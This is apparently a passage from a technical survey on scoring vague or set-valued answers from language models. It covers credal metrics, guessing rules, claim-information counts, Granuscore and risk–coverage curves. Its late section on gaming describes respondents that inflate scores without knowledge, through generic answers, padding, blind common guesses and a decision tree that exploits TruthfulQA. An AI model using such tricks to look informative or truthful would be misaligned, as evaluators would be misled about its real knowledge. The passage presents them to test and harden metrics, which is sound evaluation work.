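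*Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) describes its metric as having an objective part and a part that depends on aversion to risk. Two settings are now standard, u65 and u80, which give a two-option answer that includes the truth 0.65 and 0.80 respectively. A respondent who is certain that the truth is one of two options should name just one only if its probability is above 0.65 under u65, or above 0.80 under u80.

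For larger sets, a quadratic curve through these values gives 1.6/k − 0.6/k² for u65 and 2.2/k − 1.2/k² for u80. A true three-option answer then scores 0.47 under u65 and 0.60 under u80. The table applies the rules to Latif's law schools and lists only the most probable set of each size, because less probable sets of the same size can't score higher under any rule of this kind. *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* notes that a program can therefore find the best set quickly by sorting the options by probability and checking where to stop.

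| Guess | Probability | Levi, q = 1 | 1/k | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 0.130 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.180 | 0.340 | 0.442 | 0.544 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.130 | 0.293 | 0.411 | 0.528 |
| any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

Both u65 and u80 score "Yale or Harvard" highest, but they also give credit for an answer that rules nothing out. Under u80, "one of the four" earns 0.475, more than "Yale". An evaluator who uses these functions for coarse answers should score the full set of options as an abstention, although a respondent could still get around this rule by leaving out one very unlikely option.

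The argument from risk aversion also weakens as the number of questions grows. Zaffalon and colleagues show that the advantage of set-valued answers shrinks when the decision-maker cares about the total over many predictions, because luck averages out. The score from a coin toss has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one question, but the average score over 1,000 questions has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Risk aversion is thus a good reason to give set-valued answers extra credit when a patient will get one diagnosis, but a poor reason when an evaluator averages over a large benchmark. For a benchmark, it seems better to argue that each answer goes to a different user, who bears only that answer's risk.

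### Multiplying probability by the value of detail

Dorst and Mandelkern's rule for guesses multiplies the probability of an answer by its value if true:

P(A) × J^r,

where r is the share of options that A rules out and J is at least 1. The letter stands for William James, who wrote about the conflict between believing truths and avoiding errors. When J is 1, detail has no value and the safest answer wins. For Latif, the best guess is "any of the four" while J is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" up to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" up to 10.25, and "Yale" above that.

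The rule explains some patterns in ordinary guessing. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" has a 70% chance of being right, slightly more than "Yale or Harvard", but it sounds strange because it leaves out Harvard. Under the rule, it can never be the best guess, since "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is more probable. An answer the respondent knows is false has an expected value of zero, so the rule never encourages one. In a joint post, Dorst and Mandelkern contrast the rule on this point with Yaniv and Foster's measure for ranges.

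Skipper objects that the rule makes the choice between two guesses depend on options that neither guess includes. In his example, Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning a golf tournament, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and the remaining 1% belongs to other players. With J = 5 and one other player, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson". If the last 1% is spread over 157 or more players, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes better, even though Woods's and Mickelson's chances haven't changed. This happens because adding Mickelson makes the guess less specific by one player's share of the field, which shrinks as the field grows. Skipper admits that two favourites may stand out more against a crowd of outsiders, but he doesn't think this should change the guess.

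The objection is decisive for coarse answers because their answer spaces are huge. In the running example, giving the year rules out 99.9% of the days, and giving the decade rules out 99%. J would have to be above 5 × 10¹⁵ for the year to score higher than the decade.

Skipper's remedy is to replace the share ruled out with the logarithm of n/s, where s is again the number of options left open. The expected value is then P(A) × J^log(n/s), which is the same as

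P(A) × (n/s)^a, with a = log J.

The size of the whole field now multiplies the value of every guess by the same factor, so it can't affect which guess is best. The formula also meets Skipper's second demand, that some setting should give all guesses the same expected value when every option is equally likely. Dorst and Mandelkern's rule has no such setting. At J = 4 it values "heads" and "heads or tails" equally, but for a die a guess of four numbers scores highest. In Skipper's version that setting is a = 1, where the value of a true answer is proportional to 1/s. This is discounted accuracy again, so an account of guessing and a betting game lead to the same risk-neutral score.

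Under this remedy, if three horses have chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of J makes naming the first two the best guess. Skipper accepts this drawback, which seems tolerable because there is little reason to include the second horse and leave out the third.

A more practical difficulty is that powers grow very fast in a large answer space. At a = 1, the respondent in the running example should name the day, although it has a 95% chance of being wrong, because the day is 13 times less probable than the year but worth 365 times as much if true. The year is the best answer only when a is between 0.14 and 0.43. For two options, u65 corresponds to a = 0.62 and u80 to a = 0.32, so a setting that looks moderate for two classes can favour birthday guesses that are very likely to be wrong. The normalised gain uses a logarithm instead of a power, which makes it much less sensitive to the size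 of the answer space and a safer choice for dates.

### One number or several

Every utility fixes a trade-off between detail and error, and users may disagree about what it should be. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) lets users set the balance between accuracy and precision when comparing classifiers.

An evaluator can also avoid choosing a rate by reporting both the average gain, with false answers and abstentions counted as zero, and the error rate, which is the share of questions answered wrongly. Anyone can then compute a utility for their own penalty c by subtracting c times the error rate from the average gain. Suppose every question in a test is like the running example. A respondent that always gives years would have an average gain of 0.351 and an error rate of 35%, and one that always gives decades would have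 0.324 and 10%. The years rank first on average gain alone, but most readers who saw both numbers would probably prefer the decades.

Yona and colleagues report two numbers as well, accuracy and informativeness. Their accuracy measure doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so a reader who wants to apply a penalty also needs the abstention rate.

Ellinger and Groh trained a small model, Ministral 3 3B, to give coarser answers when it was unsure. Its accuracy on places fell from 44.09% to 31.89%, but its utility, multiplied by 100, rose from −11.97 to 4.83. Since a correct answer scores at most 1 point, the trained model's accuracy and utility imply that it answered at most 27% of the questions wrongly and gave no answer to at least 41%. Whether training improved the model therefore depends on how much value the score gives a refusal. On dates, reducing all of the original model's finer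 answers to years gave higher accuracy than training did (74.53% against 69.50%) but about half the utility (15.04 against 29.59).

They also compared answers in pairs, ranking them by preference instead of assigning points. A correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats an error, and the finer of two correct answers wins. This avoids having to decide how much extra detail would justify a given risk of error, but it treats even the smallest risk of error as worse than any loss of detail. A generic reply such as "an author" won more often than it lost against every model they tested. The comparison also favoured the original Gemma 4 31B over a trained version whose accuracy on question types left out of the training had risen from 25.42% to 36.23%, mostly because the trained model had replaced abstentions with wrong answers.

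A risk–coverage curve shows the whole trade-off. Usually, for each minimum confidence, the evaluator keeps only the answers that reach it and plots the share of those answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions that still have an answer (the coverage). Lowering the minimum raises the coverage and usually the risk.

With coarse answers, the share of questions answered is of little use, because a respondent can answer every question by naming a century. The evaluator can instead plot the error rate against the information retained, which is the average gain the answers would have if they were all true, counting an abstention as zero. The respondent gives the finest answer that reaches the required confidence. For the running example, the curve passes through these points.

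| Required confidence | Answer | Information retained | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | 14 March 1962 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| above 0.05, up to 0.15 | March 1962 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| above 0.15, up to 0.65 | 1962 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| above 0.65, up to 0.90 | the 1960s | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| above 0.90, up to 0.99 | the 20th century | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| above 0.99 | I don't know | 0 | – |

On a full test, each point on the curve is an average over many questions, and the respondent can be exact about some people and vague about others. A system whose curve is lower at every level of information makes fewer errors for the same amount of detail. If two curves cross, one system is better for users who want detail and the other for users who most need to avoid mistakes.

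The curve requires more data than a single score because the evaluator needs a confidence for each answer at each grain, and a single set of responses gives only one point. Training rewards and rankings also require a single number, which a curve doesn't directly provide. An evaluator who has to report a single score can still publish the average gain, error rate and abstention rate beside it, and check whether halving or doubling the penalty changes the ranking.

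## Scoring free text that has no list of possible answers

The measures so far need a list of possible answers, or at least a way to count them. Possible answers are easy to count for a date but hard to count for a sentence from a biography, such as "She is known for her work in the comedy genre". A biography also contains dozens of claims, and its writer may be sure of some and unsure of others. Evaluators have instead counted how many other people or things a claim would fit, given every coarse claim the same credit, estimated grain from the wording, or measured how uncertain a reader remains.

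### Counting what else a claim would fit

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose Selective Abstraction, a method that makes the uncertain parts of a long text vaguer instead of deleting them. To measure how much information survives, they have a language model split the text into single claims, each stating one fact about one subject. They then remove the subject and count how many things of the same type satisfy what remains. "Alan Turing was born in London" becomes "born in London", and the type is people. If N people exist and n of them were born in London, the information in the claim is

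I = 1 − log n / log N.

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so the claim "Alan Turing was born in London" scores 1 − 9.92/16.33 = 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28. "Alan Turing is a person" fits everyone and scores 0, while a claim that fits only its subject scores 1.

The formula is the same as log(N/n) / log N, where N is the number of people in the database and n is the number for whom the claim is true. "Born in London" conveys 9.25 bits, and picking one person out of the whole database takes 23.56 bits, so the score is 9.25 / 23.56, or about 0.39. This is the normalised gain again, but with a prior based on frequencies, because n/N is the share of people for whom the claim is true. A birth in a small village therefore scores higher than a birth in London.

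The type also affects the score. Goren and colleagues tell the model to use the type "people" for any person and broad categories such as "cities", "books" or "theories" for other subjects. The score is a normalised gain, so a claim that singles out one country from about 200 gets the same score as one that singles out one person from 12 million.

### Adding up the claims

The information in a text, I(T), is the sum of the scores of its claims after duplicates have been removed. If T′ is a vaguer version of the text T, the share of information it retains is

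φ = I(T′) / I(T).

Goren and colleagues call this share the coverage.

Suppose a text states that the woman in the running example was born on 14 March 1962 in London. Suppose also that the database has 100,000 people born in 1962, 274 of them on 14 March. The table compares this text with two versions that are more cautious.

| Text | Date | Place | Total | Information retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
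| born on 14 March 1962 in London | 0.656 | 0.393 | 1.049 | 100% |
| born in 1962 in London | 0.295 | 0.393 | 0.688 | 66% |
| born in London | 0 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 37% |

Coarsening the date keeps 66% of the information, and deleting it keeps 37%.

Adding the scores is correct only if the claims are unrelated. A text that gives both "born in London" and "born in England" would score 0.67, although the second claim adds nothing to the first. Removing duplicates doesn't fully solve this, because a claim that follows from another is not a duplicate of it. To show the model how to split a text, Goren and colleagues give it an example in which two sentences about the actress Jennifer Coolidge produce the claim "has received several accolades" as well as separate claims about her Golden Globe and two Emmys. Anyone who knows about those three awards learns nothing from the first claim.

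A stricter measure would count the people who satisfy all the claims at once. A claim that follows from earlier ones would then add zero, as it does under Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of what a statement adds to existing knowledge. But the total would reach its maximum once only one person fits, which might take two or three claims, and later claims would add nothing. Readers of a biography already know whom it is about and still want the rest of the facts. When one claim implies another, keeping only the more specific one would remove the clearest double counting and avoid this problem.

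The total also depends on how the model splits the text. Goren and colleagues tested this by having each model write its selected claims as continuous prose, then splitting the prose into claims again. Depending on the model, the second total was between 95% and 104% of the first, although the models were told not to add facts. A difference of a few percentage points between two systems is therefore weak evidence that one retains more information.

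### Missing entries and wrong counts

Gaps in the database make claims look more informative than they are, because a person with no recorded birthplace counts towards N but not towards n. If Wikidata recorded a birthplace for only a quarter of its people, and the gaps were spread evenly, the true number of people born in London would be about 81,000. "Born in London" would then score 0.31 instead of 0.39, and "born in England" 0.19 instead of 0.28. The gaps add the same amount to both scores, so they raise the vaguer claim's score by a larger proportion. "Born in England" would appear to retain 70% of the information in "born in London", when the correct figure was 62%.

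Some claims describe things a database is unlikely to record. For example, one biography in the study says the film director George Cukor was known for an "invisible hand" directing style. If a query about such a claim finds nobody, n is zero and the formula is undefined. Also, a program that translates questions into database language writes a separate query for each claim, so a vaguer claim is not guaranteed to have a larger count.

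Goren and colleagues tested the counts on 500 claims. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra estimated both numbers for each claim from its own knowledge and the web, without seeing Wikidata's counts. One person did the same for 100 of the claims. The table compares the resulting scores.

| Comparison | Claims | Correlation | Within 0.05 | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata and the person | 100 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.113 |
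| Wikidata and the agent | 500 | 0.75 | 51% | 0.135 |
| The agent and the person | 100 | 0.9998 | 100% | 0.003 |

A correlation of 0.80 shows that Wikidata usually separates vague claims from specific ones. But the average error of 0.113 is about as large as the difference in score between "born in London" and "born in England", so a single claim's score is too unreliable to tell a city from a country. For claims about people, an error that large means the count is wrong by a factor of about six. Totals should be more reliable, since the errors went in both directions and averaged only 0.005 against the person's estimates.

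The agent and the person agreed surprisingly closely. An average difference of 0.003 means that their counts typically differed by only about 5%, and two independent estimates of how many people fit a description would rarely be that close. The agent and the person may have relied on the same web pages. If so, the comparison with the person adds little to the comparison with the agent.

### Coarsening compared with deleting

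Goren and colleagues used this measure to compare two ways of handling uncertain claims. In Selective Abstraction, the model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, rates those too, and keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold. If none does, it drops the claim. When rating the vaguer versions, the model is given its confidence in the original and an instruction to rate anything the original implies at least as high. This is meant to keep the ratings consistent with the extension rule. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in these series by hand and found that in 96.2% of them, the new version was both vaguer than the previous one and implied by it.

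The alternative, which they call redaction, deletes every claim below the threshold. They drew a risk–coverage curve for each method, plotting the share of remaining claims that lack support in Wikipedia against the share of information retained. A smaller area under the curve means a smaller share of unsupported claims on average, across the levels of retained information that both methods reach.

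The tests covered five models, each given 183 requests for biographies from the FactScore benchmark and 76 questions on varied subjects from LongFact. Selective Abstraction had a smaller area than deletion in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The largest reduction was for GPT-5.2 on biographies, from 11.64 to 7.49 (both multiplied by 100), or 35.61%. The average reduction was 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact. However, judges usually preferred GPT-5.2's original texts to its abstracted ones, which was not the case for the other four models.

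Much of the benefit comes from allowing vaguer claims, rather than from writing them as an ordered series. Goren and colleagues also asked the model to revise each uncertain claim however it liked, by removing details or making them less specific. The ordered series improved on this free revision by only 7% to 8% on average, and was very slightly worse for gpt-oss-120b on biographies.

Some of the advantage over deletion may also come from how the study counts risk, because every remaining claim has equal weight, however little it conveys. Suppose a text has four claims: one is true, one is false but the model is sure of it, and two are false and the model doubts them. Deleting the doubtful claims leaves one false claim out of two, a risk of 50%. Replacing them with true but vague claims leaves the same false claim out of four, a risk of 25%. Padding a text with trivial claims lowers the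 measured risk in the same way. Weighting each claim's error by how much information the claim would convey if true would reduce this effect.

In the original Cukor biography, written by gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the claims lacked support. At a threshold of 75, the day of his birth became "in the 1890s", the share of unsupported claims fell to 38%, and the text kept 68% of its information. At a threshold of 98, the biography ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." The share of unsupported claims fell to 17%, and the text kept 18% of its information.

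### The same credit for every coarse claim

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, avoid counting by giving each claim a fixed weight. Their system can keep a claim as written (weight 1), replace it with a coarser version (0.6), or omit it (0). The specificity retained is the average weight over all the original claims. Their utility counts only the weights of supported claims and deducts 1 point for every unsupported claim that remains, whether fine or coarse.

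This method needs no database, but it gives "born in 1962" and "born in the 20th century" the same score, 0.6, as replacements for the exact date. It has the same weakness as counting levels, but allows only one level below the original. Huang and colleagues use 0.6 in all their experiments without deriving it.

They applied the system to the 11,705 claims in GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. To choose between the three options, it compared two thresholds with estimates of how well the evidence supports each version of a claim. For the "calibrated" system, they set the thresholds on separate prompts to maximise utility, subject to a limit on unsupported claims. The "fixed" system used the same thresholds in every experiment.

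| Method | Supported share of remaining claims | Specificity retained | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Coarsening, fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Coarsening, calibrated thresholds | 98.7% | 0.938 | 0.913 |

Calibrated coarsening scored highest, but it rarely coarsened anything. It kept 11,085 claims with a total weight of about 10,980, so only about 260 claims, or 2% of the original number, must have received the coarse weight of 0.6. The choice of that weight therefore has little effect on this result.

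The weight matters much more for the version with fixed thresholds, which coarsened about 2,100 claims. This version scored well below deletion with a weight of 0.6, but the same texts would score above deletion with a weight above about 0.88. A weight that high would be generous for dates, since even a month has a normalised gain of only 0.73, but it could be reasonable for replacing "31 confirmed cases" with "about 30 cases".

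Jiang and colleagues' conformal linguistic calibration instead measures a claim's precision by the size of the set of possibilities it allows, which Huang and colleagues call an "answer-set view". Unlike a fixed weight, set size distinguishes a slightly coarser claim from a much coarser one. But someone still has to decide which answers belong in the set, which is difficult for free text because it has no list of possible answers.

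### Estimating grain from the wording

Granuscore uses embeddings and needs neither a reference answer nor a count. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or phrase, giving its position in a space. In most embedding spaces, phrases with similar meanings lie close together. Granuscore's space also represents hierarchy, because its model was trained on WordNet to place general concepts near the centre and specific ones farther out.

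Ranking two GRANOLA-EQ answers to the same question by their distance from the centre alone puts them in the right order of coarseness 87.9% of the time. Granuscore also compares each phrase with 999 others chosen at random, and a second model, trained on GRANOLA-EQ, combines these measurements into one number. The final score is a percentile from 0 to 100 among about 119,000 WordNet nouns, and a higher score means a coarser phrase. For a sentence, Granuscore averages the scores of the phrases that refer to something.

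| Sentence | Granuscore |
|---|---|
| Tony Hawk was born in San Diego. | 29.32 |
| Tony Hawk was born in California. | 40.34 |
| Tony Hawk was born in the United States. | 54.77 |
| A skateboarder was born in the United States. | 74.53 |
| A sportsman was born in the United States. | 81.60 |

The full version correctly orders 89.0% of pairs of answers to the same question and 83.8% of pairs from different questions. It recovers the complete order of a question's answers 74.4% of the time. An ordinary embedding space without the hierarchy correctly orders about 71% of pairs from the same question, and counting words does no better than chance, at 51.5%.

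These results show that Granuscore can order answers, but its scores don't measure information. Going from San Diego to California adds 11 points and going from California to the United States adds 14, but those differences don't indicate how many possibilities each step leaves open. The second model also learned from the positions of answers in GRANOLA-EQ's lists, spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 4, so the scores partly reflect how many levels another language model wrote. "England" appears 487 times in those lists, at varying levels, because how coarse it is depends on the question. Granuscore takes only the answer as input, so it gives "England" the same score every time.

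Averaging causes a different problem in long texts, since a long, detailed text can get the same score as a single sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" conveys more than "The skateboarder won the competition", but the addition counts in *Granuscore* only as more information at the same grain. Refusals also score high, although they convey nothing about the subject. Across six models and four sets of questions, they averaged 72.5, while correct answers averaged 69.6. GRANOLA-EQ contains no questions with dates as answers, so there is little reason to trust the score to rank "March 1962" against "1962".

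### Asking which of two answers is finer

A person or a language model can also compare two answers directly. Ellinger and Groh gave two annotators 200 pairs of answers, each pair showing a model's answers to the same question before and after training. The annotators judged which answer was finer, whether or not either was true. They could also mark the answers as equal or not comparable, or note that one of them abstained.

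The annotators agreed on 68% of the pairs. Chance alone would produce about 29% agreement, so Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label for each pair. The table compares the automatic methods with those labels. The last three methods can only order answers, so Ellinger and Groh tested them on the 162 pairs that the annotators had ordered or called equal.

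| Judgments compared | Pairs | κ |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator and the other, before discussion | 200 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6 Luna and the final labels | 200 | 0.62 |
| Granuscore and the final labels | 162 | 0.26 |
| Word count and the final labels | 162 | 0.38 |
| Granuscore with word count, and the final labels | 162 | 0.48 |

GPT-6 Luna's labels matched the final labels more often than the annotators' initial labels matched each other. This doesn't show that the model labels grain more accurately than a person does, because the annotators had corrected some of their mistakes through discussion before settling on the final labels.

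Granuscore did much worse here than on the answer lists, and even worse than word count. The lists contain short phrases written to be finer or coarser than one another, whereas these answers are whole first sentences that can differ in several details at once. Half of the 162 pairs here were also equal in grain, so a method needs a threshold below which it ignores differences. Longer sentences often contain finer distinctions, which helps explain why adding word count improved the result. Scoring by length is risky, though, because a model can easily add words without adding detail.

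The limited agreement between people is a problem for every measure of open-ended text. Even though the annotators compared only single sentences, they called about a tenth of the pairs not comparable. That seems right for answers such as "a Scottish writer" and "a novelist", each of which has a detail the other lacks. Pairwise judgments can also only rank answers. They can show that "1962" is more specific than "the 1960s", but not whether the added detail is worth a 25-point increase in the risk of error.

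### Measuring what a reader still doesn't know

An evaluator can also give the text to a reader, ask what it might refer to, and record how uncertain the reader remains. The possible answers then come from the reader's task rather than from a database. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley did this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a language model has to find it among 24 similar ones. They asked the model for a probability for each available piece and calculated the entropy of those probabilities in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

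Each instruction had four versions, ranging from more detailed than necessary to very vague. For GPT-4.1, each step towards vagueness added about 0.31 nats of uncertainty and lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points. An increase of 0.31 nats is like having 37% more equally likely pieces to choose from. Uncertainty rose more for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, by about 0.5 nats per step, and both became much more likely to place no piece.

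The information conveyed is the initial entropy minus the entropy that remains. If all 24 pieces are equally likely at first, the entropy starts at 3.18 nats, so an instruction that leaves 1 nat has conveyed 2.18 nats.

A reader can have low uncertainty and still misunderstand. When Poelitz and colleagues put more look-alike pieces on the board, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but entropy rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats. The model often moved nearly all its confidence to one of the similar pieces instead of dividing it among them. When the pieces were shown as images, adding look-alikes changed the model's first choice on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike, compared with about 15% expected by chance.

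Scoring the probability that the reader gives to the right answer would catch such mistakes. Suppose a reader puts 90% on the wrong piece and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 23. The entropy is only 0.64 nats, so the instruction seems to have conveyed 2.54 nats. But the probability of the right piece has fallen from 1 in 24 to 0.4%, which changes its logarithm by −2.26 nats, so the reader is worse off than before the instruction. The evaluator needs to know the right answer to compute this score, but not to compute the entropy.

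How an evaluator obtains the probabilities also matters. Poelitz and colleagues compared the probabilities that GPT-4.1 stated with those it assigned internally when it named a piece. The model was right 53% of the time. Its stated probability for the chosen piece averaged 55%, but its internal probability averaged 97%, which would have made almost every instruction look perfectly clear. Even the stated probabilities separated right from wrong choices poorly, since a randomly chosen correct placement had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 65% of the time.

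The result always depends on the reader. On the recorded instructions, with the pieces shown as images, GPT-4.1's average uncertainty was 1.74 nats and GPT-5's was 0.78. An evaluator comparing texts therefore has to use the same reader throughout, because scores from a newer model would not be comparable with the old ones.

Biographies raise a further difficulty that the puzzle avoids. The right piece in a puzzle is arbitrary, so the reader can learn it only from the instruction. But a language model may have memorized George Cukor's birth date, and it will then predict the date just as confidently after reading "in the 1890s" as after reading the exact day. The evaluator can replace his name with "a film director", but a text that mentions *The Philadelphia Story* may still identify him.

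## Testing whether a score can be gamed

A score that looks reasonable can still be high for a respondent that knows almost nothing. The simplest way to check is to build such respondents and score them. Some exploits work against only one formula, such as the zero-width ranges that a fixed penalty for width encourages, but the following five respondents are worth trying against almost any score.

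1. **One grain.** It takes a real system's answers and coarsens them all to the same grain, such as the year, however sure the system is.
2. **Generic type.** It answers "an author" when asked who wrote a book.
3. **Most common answer.** It gives the likeliest answer to that kind of question without reading the name, such as "the 20th century" for every birth.
4. **Odd set.** It lists a few options that belong to no natural category, chosen because together they are often right.
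5. **Padding.** It surrounds its answer with trivial truths, such as "she was a person".

The evaluator should fix the formula, the prior and any penalty before the test. The five respondents then answer the same questions as the real systems and a respondent that always says "I don't know". Respondents 2 to 4 have no information about the people they are asked about, so they should score no higher than "I don't know". Padding shouldn't raise the score of the answer it surrounds. The one-grain respondent does have information, because its answers come from a real system, but it ignores that system's confidence, so any system that is said to match its grain to its confidence has to score higher.

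### Truth without information

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) presents a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model can get a perfect truthfulness score by saying "No comment" every time. For this reason, people also judged whether each answer was informative.

The most truthful model, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Nearly two thirds of its true answers were therefore uninformative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%. The models tested are now very old, but reporting the share of answers that are both true and informative still exposes a respondent that avoids the question. It can't grade coarse answers, though, because it counts each answer as either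 informative or not.

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version has no informativeness score. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% of these questions right with the question hidden. It discards options that imply other options and looks for the odd one out. A working version got about two thirds right. The benchmark's creators responded with *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, which describes a two-option version where the false option resembles the true one in format and length where possible. Wording can still reveal the answer. *judging by the cover* reports that 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Hiding the question is an easy test for any benchmark, and the equivalent for coarse answers is to hide the name.

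### The same grain for every question

Using the same grain for every answer wastes knowledge when a respondent is surer of some answers than of others. Suppose half the questions in a test are like the running example, and for the other half the respondent is 95% sure of the day, 98% sure of the year and 99% sure of the decade. With the normalised gain and a 1-point penalty for errors, choosing the best grain for each question gives an expected score of 0.56, compared with 0.28 for always answering with the decade, the best single grain.

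Real systems don't always achieve such an advantage. Ellinger and Groh trained four models to give coarser answers when they were unsure, then compared their answers with capped answers from the untrained models. A cap coarsens every answer finer than a single chosen grain to that grain and leaves coarser answers unchanged. The table gives the results for dates, with utility multiplied by 100.

| Model | Cap | Accuracy, capped | Accuracy, trained | Utility, capped | Utility, trained |
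|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | century | 87.11% | 55.97% | 3.40 | 3.49 |
| Ministral 3 3B | year | 74.53% | 69.50% | 15.04 | 29.59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | year | 83.96% | 70.13% | 29.25 | 37.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | year | 83.33% | 62.58% | 29.85 | 15.52 |

The cap has the higher accuracy in every row, so ranking by accuracy would put all four trained models below a respondent that ignores its own confidence. The utility results are more mixed. Only Ministral's advantage over its cap is clearly larger than chance, and the 95% interval for Qwen's advantage just includes zero (−0.29 to 16.44).

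For LFM, the smallest model, the trained version scored no higher than simply naming the century every time. The trained version got about 14% of the dates wrong and left 30% unanswered, while the century-only answers were wrong about 12% of the time and almost never missing. If the penalty for a wrong answer were even slightly above 1, the century-only answers would score higher.

Gemma did 14.34 points worse than its cap (interval 4.66 to 24.40). Training taught each model to give the finest answer on which at least 16 of its 20 sampled answers agreed. For Gemma, well over half of the training dates were exact days. But a model can repeat the same mistake across samples, and the trained Gemma got 36% of the test dates wrong, compared with at most about 15% for the capped answers.

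Ellinger and Groh chose each cap after seeing which grain gave the highest utility on the test questions. This favours the cap, so Ministral's win over it is more convincing and Gemma's loss to it slightly less so. The bias is probably small, because there were only a few grains to choose from. A fairer test would choose the cap on separate questions.

On places, training beat the best cap by 9 to 20 points for the three smaller models. Gemma's best cap was the city, which changed nothing.

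Huang and colleagues don't report a score for coarsening every claim in their long texts, but under their formula it could be no higher than 0.6, the most a coarse claim can earn. That is well below the 0.846 their unedited texts scored. If fewer than 80% of a weaker writer's claims had support, however, its unedited text would score below 0.6, and making every claim vague could look like an improvement. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness alone could make a weak system look trustworthy.

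### The generic answer

The generic respondent never makes a mistake, so an error penalty doesn't affect it. Ellinger and Groh tested such a respondent on four kinds of question from GRANOLA-EQ that they had held out of training. Its answers were "written by an author", "married to someone", "owned by an entity" and "represented by a record label". They counted all of these as correct and compared them with the models' answers under their preference rule, which ranks a correct answer above abstaining, abstaining above an error, and a finer answer above a coarser one.

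The generic answer won between 75% and 93% of the comparisons against the untrained models. The table shows the results for the trained models, along with two shares of the models' own answers before and after training.

| Model | Correct, before → after | Correct and finer than the generic answer, before → after | Generic answer beats trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.84% → 38.34% | 6.84% → 32.96% | 61.90% |
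| Ministral 3 3B | 11.58% → 36.31% | 11.54% → 34.36% | 63.93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.26% → 52.77% | 20.26% → 32.79% | 48.07% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.42% → 36.23% | 25.21% → 31.84% | 63.89% |

Qwen's row shows why this respondent is useful. Training raised Qwen's accuracy by 32.5 points, but only 12.5 of those points came from answers that conveyed more than the generic one. Over a third of the trained model's correct answers conveyed nothing beyond what the question implied.

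Ellinger and Groh also compared each model with one that always says "I don't know". The trained Qwen won 52.77% of these comparisons and lost 44.24%, so it appears better than always abstaining. If its vacuous answers counted as abstentions, it would win only about 33% and still lose 44%. The untrained Gemma, which often abstained, would then be the only model with more wins than losses. These figures are approximate because they depend on a language model's judgments of which answer is finer, but the drop in Qwen's win rate is far too large for that to matter.

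The preference rule ranks "an author" above "I don't know" because both accuracy and preference give every true answer some credit. A measure that counts only the information an answer adds to the question would give "an author" zero.

### Guessing without reading the name

The most common answer can be wrong, so its score depends on how common it is. Suppose that 90% of the people in a test were born in the 20th century, with births spread evenly across its years. The table compares three respondents that know nothing about these people with an informed one that is as sure about each person as the respondent in the running example. The level credit is calculated as if "some date" were a sixth entry in the list of answers.

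| Respondent | Plain accuracy | Level credit, λ = 0.25 | Gain, no penalty | Gain, −1 for an error | Bits, data-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Some date" | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The 20th century" for everyone | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Informed, with its best answer | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 4.42 |

With level credit, the blind guess earns 78% of the informed respondent's score. An error penalty cuts this to 28%, and a data-based prior cuts it to 3%.

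The penalty deters blind guessing only if no answer is too common. With a 1-point penalty, naming a century raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.85. If half the people in a test were born in the 20th century, always guessing that century would score −0.41 on average. In this test 90% were, so the same guess scores slightly above zero.

An evaluator can make every blind guess worth exactly zero by adapting Levi's rule at its boldest setting, with frequencies in place of equal shares. If P is the share of people for whom an answer would be true, a true answer earns 1 − P and a false one loses P. The expected score of a blind guess is then

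P(1 − P) − (1 − P)P = 0.

Someone with confidence p in an answer expects a score of p − P. In the test above, the informed respondent expects 0.09 from the century, 0.81 from the decade and 0.64 from the year. Like Levi's original, this rule barely distinguishes between fine grains. Someone who is certain of the day gains less than 0.01 by giving it instead of the year.

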